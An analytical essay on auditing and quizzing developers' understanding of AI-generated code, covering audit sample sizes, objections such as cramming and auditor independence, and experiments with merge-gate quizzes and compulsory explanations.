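Suppose a share *f* of a company's contributions would fail an audit. A random audit then has a probability of 1 − *f* of not finding a failure, and *n* random audits all find none with a probability of (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability *P* of finding at least one failure is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Solving for *n* gives the number of audits needed:

*n* = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *f*)

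If 10% of contributions would fail, a 99% chance of finding at least one takes ln(0.01) / ln(0.9), or 43.7, which rounds up to 44 audits. Bodkin and colleagues calculate this for three failure rates, on the assumption that an audit never misses a failure. The last column here drops that assumption:

| Contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance | For a 99% chance if audits catch only 60% of failures |
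|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 152 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 75 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 29 |

An audit might catch only 60% of failures because some teams study hard beforehand and others happen to get easy questions. At a true failure rate of 10%, only 6% of audits would then end in a failing grade, and it would take 75 audits to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one (ln(0.01) / ln(0.94) ≈ 74.4, rounded up).

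A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If 44 random audits find no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the rate of failing grades is below about 6.6%. But if audits catch only 60% of failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 11%.

Auditors can also fail a team that understands its work. If they did this 5% of the time, 44 audits at a company where every team understood its work would have a 90% chance of producing at least one failing grade, so the company has to look at how many teams fail. With these error rates, it should expect about two failing grades if every team understands its work and about five if a tenth do not, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

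### Objections to comprehension audits

A team could cram the night before an audit. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions, and a promise that nobody will be disciplined for failing. The follow-up questions should help, but an AI tutor could teach a team a great deal about its own code in an evening. Even with the promise, the team would still feel pressure because a bad answer could delay the company's next product.

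Cramming for an audit at least leaves the team understanding its work, but it gives the company too favourable a picture of the work nobody audited. Auditors can probably guard against this best by comparing answers with records from the time of approval, such as a note on why the team chose a 12% cut-off, though AI can write those records too.

Auditors may also be reluctant to fail a company that pays them or controls their access. As a remedy, Bodkin and colleagues favour making audits mandatory, stopping companies from choosing their own auditors, and having a separate board oversee the auditors' work. That would help a lot, but no law requires it yet. They acknowledge that auditors have few other customers to turn to because there are few leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, but neither commitment covers testing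 what staff understand.

Audits could also produce scapegoats. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a system they could not understand or control. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the people they would audit created the work and are supposed to understand it. Under their proposal, team members share responsibility, the company cannot punish them for failing, and an executive must ensure the problem is fixed.

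This answer is good for researchers who decide how to do their own work, but weaker for the hospital's overseer, who did not build the AI system and may have only fifteen minutes for each analysis. If she fails an audit, the hospital may be at fault for giving her an impossible job, yet the audit report could be used as evidence against her after an accident.

Lin and colleagues argue that people should be responsible only for what they can check and intervene in. If overseers can't meet the threshold, they want the organisation to redesign the work, narrow the overseer's role, add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to people who can meet it. A hospital should accept that rule before it audits anyone.

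Competition could weaken the audits too, even though the leaders of AI companies have, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, their own reasons to keep track of what their staff are building. People can see a risk clearly and still accept it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers under pressure to deliver who knowingly accepted code they could not yet explain. One said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code." Some then handed the maintenance to AI, which kept the work moving but made them more dependent on AI.

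A company would be most tempted to drop the audits when they were finding the most problems and so delaying the most releases. It could also weaken them quietly by pressing auditors to give more conditional passes or drop more cases. Bodkin and colleagues want the review board to track such trends, and conclude that the strongest protection would be an outside requirement that binds every competitor. That seems right, since a company that pauses alone falls behind the others.

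The shortage of examiners may be the hardest problem to solve. Auditors need to be about as expert as the people they question, and few independent organisations have such people. In the pilot that Bodkin and colleagues plan, two full-time auditors would complete about 22 audits in three months. Each audit would take roughly 45 hours of auditor time but only about seven hours of company staff time in total. At that pace, 75 audits would take the two auditors about nine months, and by then the company might be working quite differently. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore start with the leading AI companies, and they accept that the method may be difficult to extend to others.

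### A pilot that nobody has run

Comprehension audits are untested. Nobody has published results from a pilot, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their grading criteria as immature. The pilot they propose would have no power to stop a release. If 10% of contributions would fail the audit and the auditors recognized every failure they examined, the pilot would have a 90% chance of finding at least one. If they recognized only 60% of failures, the chance would fall to 74%.

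Because outright failures may be rare, the pilot would also count smaller gaps in understanding. One of its targets is 90% agreement between two auditors who grade separately before comparing notes. Two auditors who each passed 95% of topics at random would also agree about 90% of the time, so the pilot should also report a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Krippendorff's alpha.

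Bodkin and colleagues accept that if the pilot found no gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits failed to detect gaps. The company could find out by also auditing some people who had no part in the contribution, after giving them one evening to study it. If most of them passed, the audit could not distinguish understanding from cramming. If 12 out of 20 failed, the company could roughly estimate that audits catch 60% of people who don't understand the work.

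### Quizzes before merging

Asking developers whether they understand the code they are about to merge would cost much less than an oral audit, but their answers may be unreliable. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that, after a programming experiment, 33 participants rated their understanding of AI-generated code only slightly lower than that of code they had written themselves, and about half reported no difference. Yet in interviews, all of them said that they generally understand generated code less well. Their ratings may have been accurate for these particular tasks, but a company couldn't safely treat a developer's own assurance as evidence of understanding.

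Some developers use short quizzes instead. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) describes having an AI system explain each code change and end with five questions. He won't send code to colleagues, or finish reviewing theirs, until he passes. He says the quiz keeps him from working faster than he can understand. He expects AI agents to get better at checking their own work, but thinks people will still need to understand it to have good ideas about what to do next.

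Two tools can make such a quiz compulsory. *PR Quiz*, by dkamm, questions the reviewer after she approves a change. By default it skips changes of fewer than 100 lines and gives her ten minutes and three attempts. The Commit Comprehension Gate, which IslandBytes describes in *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, asks the author of a change three multiple-choice questions and blocks the merge until all three answers are right. It typically costs five to ten cents per change.

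Neither tool's developer reports any results, and both quizzes would be easy to cheat on, because the person taking them could ask a chatbot for the answers. The Commit Comprehension Gate also allows unlimited attempts, and if each question has four options there are only 64 possible combinations of answers. It stores the encoded answers in the same comment as the questions, and any programmer could decode them in seconds.

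Under better conditions, quizzes written by AI can reveal differences in understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computing students build a simple browser game. Some had a coding agent that edited their files, while others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. An AI model then wrote up to 12 questions about each student's own code. The students with the agent produced more accurate code but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the quiz. Two people who tried a dozen of the questions without seeing the code did no better than chance, so the answers were not easy to guess.

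But half of the questions tested whether students could recognise parts of their code from memory, which a reviewer with the code on screen doesn't need to do. Others asked what a piece of code was for, or what would happen if somebody changed it. Predicting the effect of a change is closest to a reviewer's job, and it was the only type of question on which the agent group did not clearly do worse.

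A quiz can also measure how fast someone reads rather than what she already understood. For this reason, *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), another experiment with AI-assisted programmers, left the code visible during its quiz but allowed only two to three minutes for four questions. That gave participants little time to catch up on reading they had put off. The ten minutes in *PR Quiz* would be enough. The longer limit is a flaw if a company wants to know whether the reviewer had read the code before approving it, but not if it only wants her to read it before the merge.

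The best evidence that a compulsory check can improve understanding comes from *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026). In this experiment, 78 novices had up to 90 minutes to build a course-booking app. A third worked without AI and a third used it freely. The rest had to explain each block of AI-written code in their own words before they could add it to the app. A second AI model graded each explanation from 1 to 5. Participants who scored below 3 got guiding questions from the model and had to try again.

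Everyone then lost access to AI. The researcher introduced a fault that made booked courses disappear when the page reloaded, and gave participants 30 minutes to repair it:

| Group | Average score of the app | Average building time | Repaired the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65% | 88 min | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Unrestricted AI | 92% | 48 min | 6 of 26 (23%) |
| AI with compulsory explanations | 89% | 65 min | 16 of 26 (62%) |

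The people who had to explain the code took about 16 minutes longer than those who used AI freely, but were far more likely to repair the fault. With groups this small, the true advantage could be anywhere from about 14 to 63 percentage points. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the comparisons between people who chose how to use AI.

But the result may not reflect a general gain in understanding. The explanation prompt asked how the code handled "state updates", meaning changes to the data the app keeps track of, and the fault was in that part of the app. A fair test would also include faults that the prompt didn't hint at. The repair task followed immediately, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. Sankaranarayanan also accepts that the explanations might only add work for experienced developers.

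Participants needed an average of 2.4 attempts to pass each check, and 72% at first found the checks annoying or an obstacle. Sankaranarayanan reports that 62% of the rejected explanations merely repeated the prompt or the names in the code, but also that the software never stored the text of the explanations, so it is unclear how anyone arrived at this figure.

Developers who face the same check several times a day may learn which phrases satisfy it. Lin and colleagues call this "ritualization". They recommend asking for explanations only when the work is unfamiliar, uncertain or high-stakes, and asking questions specific to that work.
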